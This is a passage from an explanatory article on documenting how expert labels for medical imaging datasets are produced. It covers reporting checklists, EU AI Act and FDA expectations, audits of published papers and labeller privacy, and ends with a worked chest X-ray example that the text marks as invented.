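| Agreement between labellers | No | Yes, as patterns of disagreement | Yes | Yes |
| One labeller's consistency | No | No | No | Yes |
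| How disagreements were settled | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Individual labels | No | How they relate to the final labels | Yes | No |

CrowdWorkSheets also includes a question that the others lack, "What assumptions do you make about annotators?" A team that answered honestly might have to state that it assumes the radiologist is always right, and would then have to defend or test that assumption.

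Datasheets, CrowdWorkSheets and CLAIM have no direct question about what else labellers could see as they worked. CLAIM does require enough detail about the test set for another investigator to repeat the labelling, which ought to include what the labellers could see. STARD, a 2015 guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, explicitly requires researchers to report whether the people who set the reference standard had access to clinical information and to the results of the test under study. STARD-AI extends STARD to AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, from the EQUATOR Network, dates the extension to September 2025. *AUDIT-AI*, a research project that has mapped its protocol to the new checklist, counts 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised.

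STARD-AI applies to accuracy studies, so a team that releases a dataset without such a study has no reason to complete its checklist. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns that AI reporting guidelines serve different purposes and are not interchangeable. A team that publishes labelled scans could start with the questions in Healthsheet, then add those in CLAIM about repeat readings and those in STARD about what information the labellers had.

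In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues also recommend that researchers write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because the older term suggests that someone knows the absolute truth, while a medical label may be uncertain. The new term is more accurate, but researchers who use it still have to explain who set the standard and how.

### What regulators require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists annotation and labelling among the operations this covers, along with the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. A company that treats a radiologist's opinion as proof of disease is making such an assumption. Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures, according to a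 summary by VDE, a German technical association. Article 10 doesn't set a minimum number of labellers or a minimum level of agreement.

The act is binding and in force, but Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the act and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says they will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

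Harmonised standards should give more detail, and a system built to them is presumed to comply with the act's matching requirements. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A team labelling data now therefore can't know exactly what an inspector will expect in 2028, but it can keep the information it couldn't reconstruct later.

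The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommended that manufacturers describe how many clinicians set the reference standard, what qualified them and how they resolved disagreements. Even final guidance would not bind manufacturers, who may satisfy the law in another way, but agency reviewers can ask for missing information before they clear a device.

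### What published papers report

Research papers often omit who labelled the data and how reliable the labellers were. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined papers that applied machine learning to social media, and checked whether each reported who the labellers were, what qualified them, what instructions they received and whether several people had labelled the same items independently. It found that practice varied widely. It also pointed out that major textbooks often skip how training data is made and concentrate on what happens to it afterwards. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) extended the audit to a much broader range of disciplines, including some where only a trained specialist can label the data.

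Medical imaging has had a reporting checklist, CLAIM, since 2020, but papers in the field have not followed it closely. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers on brain tumours against the original CLAIM. The papers reported an average of 20 of the 42 items (range 10 to 31), and ground truth was among the areas that needed improvement. The papers date from 2018 to 2021, so some predate the checklist. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system. A total score gives equal weight to a missing trial registration and a missing account of who labelled the scans.

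The more recent review, by Munir and her co-authors, covers papers from 2020 to 2025. They criticise "systemic failures in positional legibility", meaning that readers can't tell whose point of view the labels reflect. They based this criticism on themes they found in the papers, not on a count of how many left something out.

These audits measure only what was reported. A team may have measured agreement carefully and then cut the figure to save space, but a reader who finds no figure can't tell that team from one that never checked.

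### Building more than one ground truth

Högberg and colleagues, who criticise the oracle and neutral-sensor assumptions, want dataset creators to document what they did, how other choices could have led to different results, and the conditions under which their labels are suitable for a new setting. No standard vocabulary for describing these limits exists yet, and they call for one. They also want conferences to add questions about ground truth to their submission checklists, and universities to teach machine learning students to work with experts from other fields.

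Högberg and colleagues' most practical proposal is to construct several ground truths for one problem, evaluate models on each and compare the results. They want this kind of test to become standard. They cite a study in which Recht and colleagues selected images for the ImageNet collection in different ways from the same source and found large changes in models' accuracy.

A project that has stored every expert's label can score a model against the majority's answer, against any positive answer and against the settled label without any new readings. Recruiting a second panel is much more expensive, but the panel could label a random sample of 200 items instead of the whole collection. As with measures of agreement, the team should choose its main ground truth before it sees any scores. Comparing the scores shows how much a result depends on the choice of ground truth, but not which ground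 truth is right.

Högberg and colleagues also introduce the term "situated reliability" to mean that labels and the models trained on them are reliable only in a given context. They cite a case in which undocumented processing made a public collection of MRI data artificially easy to work with, and performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied the model to newly collected data. Situated reliability is a concept that nobody can calculate for a dataset. Taken literally, it would also rule out almost any reuse, since no two hospitals are identical. A later user needs to know which differences matter, and can often find out by having local experts label a small sample and comparing the model's score on it with the published score.

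### Is this too much work?

Högberg and colleagues reply to this objection that the work is necessary if ground truths are to be meaningful and people are to use them appropriately. That may be true, but it won't persuade a team that has run out of money. *Datasheets for Datasets* concedes that a datasheet will always take time, and that teams will probably write one only if it fits into the way they already work. It also mentions that the answers in a datasheet can expose a company to legal risks, for example by revealing proprietary information.

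Recording these facts is much easier during labelling than afterwards. Labelling software can automatically log who gave each label, when and under which instructions, but reconstructing this information two years later may be impossible. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the datasheet template for people who document machine translation data that others created. It dropped every question about cleaning and labelling because these people would most likely not know the answers.

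Experts' time is the main expense, and most of it goes into the labels themselves. If radiologists give 4,000 labels at a minute each, the work takes about 67 hours, and 400 hidden repeats add less than 7 hours. Somebody else might take a day to fill in a one-page form.

Language models can help document older datasets. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes a chain of prompts that searches a dataset's existing documents for an account of how the data was gathered, refines the answer, then classifies and summarises the method. Another prompt searches for details about the people who gathered the data. This could save hours of reading, but it can't recover anything the original team never wrote down.

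### Protecting the labellers

Records that help people judge labels can also reveal who the labellers are. Radiologists might reasonably object if strangers could look up how many nodules each of them missed. CrowdWorkSheets therefore asks for statistics about the group instead of individual profiles, and advises developers to take extra care if they publish personal characteristics. It also asks whether labellers knew how the team would release the data and whether they can withdraw their labels later.

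Group statistics protect the privacy of a crowd of 500 much better than that of a panel of four. If a record gives the average experience of four radiologists, any three who share their own figures can work out the fourth's. Healthsheet's suggested details include age, gender, ethnicity and country of origin, which would effectively identify four people at a named hospital.

If the panel is small, the team can instead replace names with codes that still show which labels came from the same person. It can describe experience in broad terms, such as "all more than five years", and publish only characteristics that could plausibly affect the labels. Specialist training is relevant to reading a scan. Ethnicity probably isn't, but it may well be relevant to judging whether a message is racist. Codes don't guarantee anonymity, because colleagues may recognise someone's working pattern from the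 times on the labels. The team also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so before labelling starts it should explain that withdrawing won't remove a labeller's data from those copies.

### A completed record

Khan, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *MS-DKC*, use a structured card describing a medical dataset to decide whether to accept, adapt or reject a model for it. A later user can also work in the other direction and decide whether a dataset suits a planned use. **The record below is invented. The dataset, hospitals and radiologists do not exist.**

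| Invented example | Chest X-ray nodule set |
|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 standing chest X-rays, one per adult patient, taken at two hospitals in 2023 and 2024 |
| Meaning of the label | Whether a radiologist can see a lung nodule at least 6 mm wide on the X-ray (yes or no). Not a diagnosis of cancer |
| Intended use | Tools that decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first |
| Labellers | Four certified radiologists, coded R1 to R4, all with more than five years' experience. Two specialise in chest imaging. Nobody dropped out |
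| What they saw | The X-ray only, in a different random order for each radiologist. No history, earlier images or software suggestions |
| Instructions | Version 2, attached. Version 1 did not mention calcified nodules, which count as "yes". The radiologists relabelled all 300 scans they had read under version 1 |
| Labels per scan | Two, given independently by rotating pairs. Each radiologist read 1,000 scans |
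| Agreement between radiologists | Both "yes" on 240 scans, both "no" on 1,580, split on 180. Raw agreement 91%, Fleiss's kappa 0.67 |
| Consistency of each radiologist | 100 hidden repeats each, at least six weeks later. 28 of 400 answers changed (7%) |
| Disagreements | The pair exchanged anonymous comments. Of 180 split scans, 95 became "yes", 65 became "no" and 20 stayed unresolved |
| Outside check | 210 patients had a CT scan within three months as part of their care. It showed a nodule of at least 6 mm in 128 of 160 patients labelled "yes" and 9 of 50 labelled "no" |
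| Removed before labelling | 190 bedside X-rays and 50 duplicates |
| Available | Every original answer with the radiologist's code, and the settled labels. The codes do not show who the chest specialists are |
| Review needed if | The 6 mm threshold changes |

A company should not use this dataset to test an app that would tell people, with no radiologist involved, that their lungs contain no nodules. A "no" label means that radiologists saw no nodule on an X-ray, but the app's users would take "no" to mean that there was no nodule. Of the patients labelled "no", 50 had a CT scan, which found a nodule in 9 of them (18%). The test would count detecting any of these nodules as a false alarm and missing it as a correct answer. The share among all 1,645 "no" labels is probably below 18%, because doctors presumably had some reason to order those scans, but the record provides no way to estimate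 it.

A hospital could accept the same data for a different purpose, such as choosing between two tools that move standing X-rays with probable nodules to the front of the queue. Radiologists will still read every image, so a nodule missed by a tool would delay the reading but not falsely reassure the patient. The label's meaning fits that decision, and neither developer trained its tool on these scans.

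With the individual answers, the hospital can score the tools against two ground truths. Suppose both tools wrongly flag the same number of the 1,580 scans that two radiologists labelled "no".

| What counts as a nodule | Scans | Tool X flags | Tool Y flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists said "yes" | 240 | 228 (95%) | 204 (85%) |
| At least one said "yes" | 420 | 288 (69%) | 354 (84%) |

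Tool X finds more of the nodules that both radiologists saw, but tool Y does better when the disputed scans are also counted. After discussion, the radiologists decided that 95 of the 180 disputed scans did show a nodule, so many of tool Y's extra flags are probably correct. The other extra flags only cause scans to be read earlier. Of the nodules that both radiologists saw, tool Y misses 24 more than tool X, and the hospital should look at those scans before it decides. It should also have its own radiologists label a few hundred local X-rays, leaving out bedside images because this dataset can't be used to judge the tools on them.
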